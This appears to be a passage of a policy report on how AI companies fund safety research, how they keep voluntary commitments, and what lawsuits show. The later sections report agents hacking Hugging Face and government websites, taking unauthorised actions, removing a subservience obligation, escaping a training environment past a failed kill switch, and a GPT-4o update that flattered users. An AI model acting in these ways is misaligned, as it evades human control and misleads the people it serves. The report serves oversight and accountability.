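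The 6% is a share of R&D compute, so it also leaves out the compute that serves customers. The numerator is harder to define, because "safety work" could include studying a model's internal computations, testing it for knowledge of weapons, or training the filters that screen users' requests. Some research makes models both safer and more capable, as training on human feedback did. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their research to get around it. They would rather count harmless work as capability research (research that makes models more powerful) than let capability research pass as something else. Such a strict rule would probably give Anthropic a lower figure than one that counted everything of some use to safety.

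A company can give safety a small share of its compute without neglecting it, because safety research often needs less compute than training does. A researcher can learn a lot about a finished model by running it a few thousand times, whereas training its successor may occupy a data centre for months. A safety team may therefore have all the chips it can use but too few people or ideas. The Superalignment team clearly had too few chips, since it kept asking for more. How often a company refuses its safety researchers' requests for compute might be a better measure of its priorities than the percentage they receive.

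### One company, four percentages

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants companies to publish regular, audited accounts of how they use their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates this with an invented company. Out of every 100 units of compute, the company uses 64 for capability research, 4 for other research such as safety, 4 for classifiers that check for misuse and about 20 for serving customers, and it leaves 7 idle.

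If all 4 units of other research are safety research, the company could give four honest answers to the question of how much compute goes to safety:

| What counts as safety | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 4 of 68 (6%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | 8 of 72 (11%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |

The second row also adds the classifiers to the research total, as a company might if it treated them as part of its safety programme. The highest figure is almost three times the lowest, even though the company allocates its chips the same way in each case.

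A similar calculation for Anthropic is possible but rough. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) uses the company's accounts to estimate that serving paying customers takes at most 27–38% of its compute spending. If it took that much and R&D took the rest, safety work would make up about 4% of the total. The safety share would be lower if some of the remaining compute served free users or sat idle.

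Companies should report the resources they use to run classifiers separately from those they use for safety research. There is a good case for counting classifiers as safety work, because they protect the public from some of the most serious kinds of misuse. They can also use a lot of compute. The monitoring OpenAI introduced for Astra had a computing overhead of about 20%. But a company with twice as many customers has about twice as many requests to screen, so a combined safety figure would grow with its sales even if it did no more research.

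### Staff, money and missing figures

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published anything comparable to Anthropic's 6%. Outsiders would need to know what share of their research compute goes to safety, how many people work on it full time, what it costs, and what counts as safety in each figure. For Google and Meta, a share of the whole company's compute would not help much, because their data centres also run search engines and social networks.

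The Future of Life Institute tried to fill some of these gaps by surveying companies for its 2026 index. The survey included nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and recommended that it build one. Because xAI had not answered the survey, this doesn't show that it has no such team, though a company with a large safety team would have good reason to mention it.

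Headcounts would also be hard to compare, because companies could count different jobs as safety work. Alibaba, for example, divides safety between the team behind its Qwen models and its security team. If it counted everyone who protects its servers from hackers, it could appear to have more safety staff than a company with far more alignment researchers. Headcounts will also become less informative as AI does more of the research. One person directing a hundred AI agents may get more done than a team of ten, if the company provides enough compute to run the agents.

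The best-known pledge came from OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", meaning protecting society from AI risks much as the cybersecurity industry protects it from hackers. The Foundation did not say in the announcement how it would divide the money between the two or when it would spend it. Most of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so how much it can give depends on OpenAI's commercial success. The pledge is also a poor guide to priorities inside the company, because the money could fund outside work, such as helping hospitals repair their software, without giving OpenAI's own safety researchers more computing power.

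### What outsiders think companies should spend

Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6%, but the two numbers measure different things, because a budget includes salaries and "ethical use" may cover work on fairness or privacy that Anthropic did not count.

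Spending on salaries alone is unlikely to raise safety's share of a company's research budget to a third. Suppose compute makes up 70% of research costs and staff the other 30%. If safety gets 6% of the compute and a fifth of the research staff, it gets about 10% of the budget. To reach a third without giving safety more compute, the company would have to put 97% of its research staff on safety.

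Some newer proposals set a minimum for compute instead. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes reserving a share of compute for safety research that companies carry out in the open. Companies would find it harder to pass off capability research as safety research, because other scientists could read the results. Openness would be better suited to studies of how models reason than to work on jailbreak defences, which attackers would also read. Lifland and colleagues spent about a week on their ideas and call them tentative.

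Larsen and Dean propose capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Under a somewhat milder cut, capability research at their invented company might fall from 64 units to 19, safety and similar research might rise from 4 to 11, and customers might receive about half of all compute.

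Safety would then take 37% of research compute, which is above Bengio's target of a third, but only 11% of total compute. Most of that increase comes from the cut in capability research. If capability research had stayed at 64 units, the same 11 units would have been 15% of research compute. A target set as a share of research can therefore greatly affect the speed of AI development while adding fairly little to safety research.

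IFP, an American think tank, prefers a conditional rule under which companies would have incentives to move resources only if automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk. The resources could go to research that makes automation safer, or to spreading useful applications of AI. This rule avoids slowing research that turns out to be harmless, but it requires agreement on when the threshold has been passed. Anthropic and METR did not fully agree on this in the summer of 2026.

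Any of these rules would need reliable accounts of compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors have to check both how a company uses the chips they can see and whether it has hidden ones. Otherwise a company could meet its safety minimum in one data centre and continue forbidden research in another.

### Whether customers or capability research should pay

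A company that gives safety more compute has to give something else less. Gan's model compares taking that compute from customers with taking it from capability research. The measure is how much each option reduces the risk of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI, for a given loss of service to customers.

The model follows one developer from the point at which AI can automate coding until it outperforms top experts at everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. This is already more generous to safety than Anthropic's estimate, since 5 units out of 55 is 9% of research compute. Total compute doubles every six months. The main assumptions are:

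- **Capability.** For a given model, the speed of research grows with the square root of the compute it receives. Halving capability research's share therefore cuts its speed by 29%, and because total compute keeps growing, the finish moves back by only 4.1 months.
- **Safety knowledge.** Half of the initial rate of learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the company learns from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. If *s* is that share in per cent, the rate of learning relative to the start is ½ + ½√(*s*/5), so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth.
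- **Danger.** The monthly hazard is (*h* + *kv*) × *e*^(−*N*). Here *h* is the risk of having a model of a given ability around for a month, *k* is the risk from each further gain in ability, *v* is the speed of progress and *N* is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress means more months of exposure, but also more time to learn.
- **Customers.** The value of the service grows with the square root of the compute behind it, so each further unit costs customers more than the last.

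A regulator then minimises the chance of catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months, and no milestone may arrive more than a year late.

With these settings, taking compute from customers and using more of it early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Using compute early helps because knowledge gained in the first months reduces every later danger. Gan took the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario and does not present it as an estimate. The model's assumption about how productive safety research is also rests on a judgement from that scenario, which Gan interprets to mean that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. The results depend on these judgements, so someone who thinks safety research is less productive should expect a smaller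 benefit.

Under a simpler rule with constant shares, this requires raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 14.8% and cutting customers' share from 45% to 35.2%. Safety research gets almost three times as much compute, but by Gan's formula its rate of learning rises by only about 36%.

Starting from that allocation, moving a unit of compute to safety from capability research reduces the hazard 25% more than moving a unit from customers, because safety researchers also gain time before each new ability arrives. However, it makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be released when capability research is finished. If all the released compute can serve customers at once, taking compute from customers reduces the hazard more per unit of lost service, by 0.084 compared with 0.062 for taking it from capability research. If none of it can, taking compute from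 capability research is better, with a reduction of 0.111 per unit. The better source switches from capability research to customers when customers' share of compute after capability research is finished rises above 63.5%.

A regulator that let customers lose more service would take more of the compute from capability research. Each further cut hurts customers more as they have less compute left, and in every case Gan calculates, taking compute from capability research does less harm once the permitted loss of service reaches about a third. A company that already devotes much of its compute to capability research also loses less time when it gives up a little. Gan finds that when research uses more than about 64% of compute, the compute should come from research even if customers could use everything research gives up.

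Gan applies this to Anthropic, where at least 73% of compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts, and concludes that capability research would be the cheaper source there. This is plausible but less certain than it looks, because some of that spending is not on capability research. Also, if customers' share were 38%, the top of Gan's range, the remaining 62% would be just low enough to reverse the conclusion.

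The model leaves out much of what makes the choice hard for a real company. It has one developer and represents rivals only by a deadline. It also assumes that the regulator can see exactly how the developer uses its compute and can enforce the allocation. In the main version, the danger ends once AI outperforms the experts, which is an optimistic assumption. Gan finds that letting some danger continue barely changes who should pay, although it would affect how safe the result is.

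For anyone setting a minimum safety budget, the most useful result may be that a fixed share, chosen before people know how well safety research works, does almost as well as a better-informed choice. The exception is safety work that also makes models more capable, which also makes the 6% hard to interpret. Gan also finds that capability research becomes the better source of compute for safety when much of safety progress happens without dedicated compute. If safety research does need fewer chips than training, slowing capability research to give safety researchers more time may help them more than extra compute would.

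## How company conduct compares with company promises

A company's figure for safety compute depends on what it chooses to count. It has less choice in how its conduct is described, because it either published a promised report or did not, and either sold a model or held it back. Several groups have scored companies against checklists of good practice, which cover many companies at once but give a promise that is easy to keep as much credit as a difficult one. Decisions that required a company to give up time or money are therefore often more informative.

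### The White House promises at the end of 2024

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight promises of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions. It scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the promise described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

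OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, partly because the promises were most relevant to their work. Some of the other companies develop few models of their own, so a promise to protect unreleased models applied less to them.

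The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Their average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores.) A zero here is weak evidence of neglect, because a company with strong security may keep the details secret to avoid helping attackers. Eight companies also scored zero on bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Those scores are harder to excuse, because a bounty only works if outsiders know about it.

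The scoring was generous in places. Eight companies that made no models for generating pictures or sound each received all four points on the four questions about marking AI-generated pictures and sound. Apple, which did make such models, earned only four points in total. Without those four questions, Anthropic's score would fall from 80% to 77%, but Palantir's would fall from 37% to 27%.

A company could also earn a point with one good piece of evidence, even if its other conduct counted against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research even though it had disbanded its Superalignment team seven months before the cut-off, reportedly without ever giving the team the compute it had promised.

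The scores also cannot show that the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they would have wanted to do that anyway for marketing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming that covered every risk the White House had listed, and only those two had agreements to let a US government institute test their models directly. These practices do little to attract customers, so they are better evidence of commitment than most of the other practices that earned points.

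### Nine companies and seven reviewers

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then each graded the companies in the domains that suited their expertise. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

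| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
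| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. The domain for current harms, for example, includes four sets of benchmark scores, user privacy and the company's record of serious incidents. A reviewer who trusts benchmarks and one who cares mainly about incidents could give the same evidence quite different grades. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C means that the reviewers agreed or that a B and a D were averaged. SaferAI, by contrast, published its reasoning for every score.

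This discretion lets an expert notice when a long, detailed document commits a company to nothing. It probably also explains why OpenAI scored 83% in Wang and colleagues' assessment but got a C in the index. Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept their promises, which were modest, while the index's reviewers could judge whether companies had done enough.

The institute's own priorities affect the grades mainly through its choice of domains. It campaigns on extreme risks, and it made existential safety a sixth of the overall grade, although it acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover the subject. Every company scored badly in that domain. Without it, Anthropic would have scored about 2.9 out of 4.3 instead of 2.66, which would raise its grade from C+ to B-, but the order of the top four companies would not change.

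Two of the ten indicators for information sharing have more to do with the institute than with safety. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could think such a ban bad policy and still be careful. If the indicators are weighted equally, each of these two could move the overall score by only about 0.07 points. That is far less than the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but more than the gap between Z.ai, which answered the survey and scored 0.88, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not and scored 0.87.

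The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were true. Under this method, a company's silence can look like bad practice. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not answer the survey, and a reader cannot tell how much of the fall was due to its conduct rather than the missing answers.

### Late reports and shorter tests in 2025

In 2025, several companies released models before publishing the expected safety reports. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July, also without a card.

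Ordinary pressure to release seems to have led the companies to put speed ahead of openness in these cases. They could argue that they had broken no promise, because the White House commitments called for reports on significant new models but set no deadline, and a company could decide for itself that a model was experimental or not significant enough. A company that published no card may still have run its tests, but the public could use the model before outside researchers could check what the company had tested, which defeats much of the purpose of publishing.

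The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on some models from months to days. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Both could be true, since a computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight. But automation helps less when testers are looking for dangers that no existing question covers.

Short outside tests continued in 2026. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and ran a small number of its own tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR called its assessment preliminary and disclosed that it had worked unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

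### Anthropic holds back a model that can hack

By contrast, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos in 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model found thousands of flaws that software makers did not know about, in virtually every major operating system and browser. It wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic waited until June to publicly release Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards.

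Anthropic gave up sales to ordinary customers during those months and gave its rivals time to catch up. The financial loss is hard to estimate because the restriction also brought valuable publicity. Every large company and government learned from it that Anthropic had a model that could break into almost any computer. But Anthropic could have had most of that publicity, and the sales as well, if it had released the model with a warning.

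Anthropic's managers restricted a model because of cyberattacks, although the current version of the company's framework treats them as only a peripheral risk. This is good evidence that the company takes cyberattacks more seriously than its framework suggests. It is also a reason for caution, because the framework's thresholds would not oblige different managers to restrict the next such model.

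Within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security. The suspension cost Anthropic a good deal, but it is not evidence of the company's priorities because the company did not choose it. It does show that a government and a developer can disagree about whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

### OpenAI reports on its own agents

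In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed three intrusions from its own safety tests the same month, as Liu (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in an article on OpenAI's decision to slow its training. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that recent models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine evaluation.

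OpenAI responded on 16 September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published with six reports on worrying behaviour from the previous six months. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) says that in one of them, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". OpenAI also introduced a process for reporting safety problems inside the company, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

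OpenAI calls this reporting framework voluntary. By publishing the reports, it accepted bad headlines while it was preparing to go public, and it gave critics and regulators material to use against it. A company that cared only about its image would have preferred not to disclose that its agents had misbehaved in private.

However, OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and far more than six were under investigation. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security experts were examining tens of thousands of incidents flagged as problematic, according to Krylova (2026), who summarised an Axios report for the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The incidents included attempts to hack websites and get round safeguards, both in tests and in real use. Many may be trivial, so the total is not directly comparable with OpenAI's six published cases.

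Companies also cannot disclose incidents they have not noticed. Krylova cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's agents had tried to break into US government websites over the summer, and that the developers had learned of it only recently. The number of published incidents is therefore a poor measure of safety, because a developer that watches its agents closely will find more misbehaviour than one that does not, and will look worse if it reports its findings honestly.

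### OpenAI stops some of its training twice

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for the latest models it planned to release. It paused for two weeks in response to the attack on Hugging Face and to tests suggesting that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety.

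The framework explains part of this decision. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI had to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In mid-August, OpenAI only suspected that Astra was at that level, so it acted a little before the rule clearly applied. The framework's thresholds did not cover the Hugging Face attack, because none dealt with a model that escapes from a test.

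The pause came at a difficult time for OpenAI's business. Liu cites reports that the company's revenue grew by 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic earned over $11.5 billion in the second quarter, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. OpenAI would still have earned roughly $500 million a week from its existing models while training was paused. It lost time on future models, though Sam Altman still expected a new model soon and said the delay would affect later releases.

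Some online commenters quoted by Liu suspected a marketing trick or a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders cannot rule this out, but the new monitoring makes it less likely, because it took a good deal of compute that a false excuse would not have required. OpenAI required the monitoring whenever models at or above the level of its Sol model used tools in this kind of training or evaluation, and aimed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity.

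In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. The company's incident report linked the pause to an internal research model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026). Krylova reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was satisfied that extra safeguards were in place. With no fixed end date, this pause could set OpenAI back more than the one in August, but it also left OpenAI to judge whether it had met its own condition.

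The Preparedness Framework, the company's main set of voluntary rules, did not require this second pause, because it had no threshold for loss of control. The company nonetheless stopped several models because of that risk. The Frontier Governance Framework, which covers loss of control, may have played a part.

OpenAI also did more than it had offered to do earlier in the year. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the option of a pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that their endorsements applied only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together. Neither company promised to stop first. OpenAI then stopped some training twice without waiting for its rivals, though it did talk to Anthropic and Google about pausing.

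Companies may still benefit from such caution. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, connected the companies' warnings with the coming US elections and their plans to sell shares. An OpenAI spokesperson cited the pause in response. But investors probably don't mainly reward restraint. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years, and frontier developers will have to outpace competitors to earn that money back. Investors who have paid for fast progress are unlikely to welcome a pause with no end date.

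In the same Associated Press report, Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. The decisions to restrict Mythos and pause training partly support her argument, because they all concerned hacking or escape from containment, not discrimination, emotional dependence or wrong medical advice.

At least one company has acted on a harm that its safety framework leaves out. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users too much. But OpenAI could simply bring back the previous version, so it gave up far less than it would have by pausing the training of its best models.

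### What METR could see and the public could not

Outsiders have to take most of these explanations on trust, because the companies hold the evidence. Anthropic gave one outside group, METR, much better access in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

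In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

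The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of this index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

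Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up other developers' work.

Anthropic has a respectable reason for the redactions, since publishing a training method could help every other developer move faster and make the whole industry less safe. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is more than they usually learn from a system card.

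Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that there was one jump with Mythos and no lasting change in the pace of progress. That argument is much harder to sustain once the company's unreleased models are included. Outsiders might therefore have underestimated the speed of progress even if they had analysed all the public data correctly.

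Anthropic's public and private accounts also differed. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

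The public statement accurately described Anthropic's best guess but left out the doubt. That doubt mattered because a doubling in the pace of progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A reader would naturally have concluded that the company was safely below the threshold, when its own staff thought the company might already have crossed it.

METR is an imperfect substitute for public scrutiny. It depends on Anthropic and other developers for access, and Mills reports a wider lack of trust in evaluators with close ties to the industry. However, METR's record with Anthropic suggests that it will disagree in public. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

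Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions as necessary for it to happen at all. He also supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Legislators could then read the full assessment, and Anthropic would no longer be the only one deciding who sees the evidence.

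## What lawsuits and military contracts show

Courts, like Congress, can force a company to hand over evidence it would rather withhold. A family can also sue over a single death, a kind of harm that safety frameworks mostly leave out. Military contracts show which uses of a model a company will refuse when a powerful customer asks for them.

### OpenAI withdraws a model that flattered its users

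On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it much too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

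OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can reward flattery, so the new signal probably weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but the release process tested for neither. OpenAI gave the users' ratings more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

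The tests that could block an OpenAI release dealt mostly with malicious users. The company used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. It therefore treated flattery as a peripheral risk, and released a model that flattered users even though people inside the company had noticed something wrong.

OpenAI then promised to treat deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even without exact measurements. If it keeps that promise, these risks are now central under its own rules. But it made the promise in a blog post and did not add the risks to its Preparedness Framework, so outsiders have little to check its conduct against.

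OpenAI withdrew the new version after feedback from users, about four months before the best-known lawsuit over a ChatGPT user's death. That suit cannot have caused the withdrawal, although OpenAI may have feared future ones. Commercial pressure isn't an obvious explanation either, because the trial users had preferred the new version.

### Parental controls after a family sues

In August 2025, a California family sued OpenAI over their teenage son's suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him draft a suicide note and discouraged him from seeking help. The Peak's *OpenAI bolsters ChatGPT mental health safeguards* reports that OpenAI announced improvements "mere hours" after news of the suit. The flattering update did not contribute to the boy's death, since he died on 11 April, two weeks before its release.

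OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said the company had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it speak sooner. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month and said the work was already under way. OpenAI released the controls on 29 September (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025).

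The lawsuit may not have been the only reason for the controls. The day before OpenAI's August announcement, 44 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and eleven other companies, telling them to stop hurting children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). OpenAI had also written about users in distress a few weeks earlier. Some of the work probably came before the lawsuit, because 34 days is not long to design, build and test such a system from nothing.

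OpenAI says the cases changed when it spoke publicly, but it is harder to tell whether they also changed what it built. Planning documents from before August could settle the question. The family's lawyers may obtain them, but the public may never see them.

Later safeguards also followed some kind of pressure:

| Date | Safeguard at OpenAI | Pressure in the preceding months |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Parental controls | The family's suit and the letter from 44 attorneys general |
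| October 2025 | Training for conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance | The same |
| January 2026 | Age prediction, with stricter settings for users who are probably minors | Seven more suits and another letter from attorneys general |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's suit and an investigation by several states |

The seven suits' claims include wrongful death, assisted suicide and negligence, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was under almost constant pressure, so any safeguard it introduced would have followed a lawsuit or an official letter. The timing therefore does little to show that one prompted the other, unless the safeguard addresses a specific complaint or the company cites that complaint as its reason.

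The October update suggests that OpenAI could have done more earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that compliance with OpenAI's own rules rose from 27% to 92% in conversations about psychosis, from 77% to 91% on suicide and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence. OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests, so these numbers may not describe ordinary conversations well. But if one round of work can nearly double a score, the score probably started low more because OpenAI had paid the problem too little attention than because it was technically difficult.

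OpenAI also disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. With the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in April 2025, that would be 750,000 people a week. A small change in how the chatbot responds could therefore affect many vulnerable people, though the figure does not show that ChatGPT made any of them worse, since people in despair turn to whatever is available.

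### Nine states sue OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide, weakened users' critical thinking and got children addicted. It accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while knowing the dangers. Florida wants civil penalties and an order to stop OpenAI collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

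Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to plan attacks, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. Arizona also alleges that the chatbot sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents.

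OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system is perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that all the incidents in the suits may have happened before ChatGPT for Teens appeared in August. The states doubt that the current version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they worked.

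The states' suits also cover OpenAI's rogue agents. One sentence of Idaho's complaint mentions lost loved ones, cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. The suits don't separate central from peripheral risks because consumer protection law is concerned with whether a company misled its customers, and a false assurance about bedtime conversations can break the same law as one about hacking.

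Florida quotes OpenAI's definition of safety, which includes enabling AI's benefits, as an example of misleading marketing. Defining safety this broadly gives a state many more ways to argue that the company has fallen short.

The complaints are weak evidence of what happened. Florida claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief", which means it expects to prove it later. It supports its account of Altman's character with the New Yorker's investigation, so treating the article and the complaint as two sources would count the same interviews twice. It also cites a finding that about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events contain errors, but that figure covers several companies' chatbots and does not show how often ChatGPT is wrong. State attorneys general are usually elected, so they can also benefit politically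 from suing an unpopular company.

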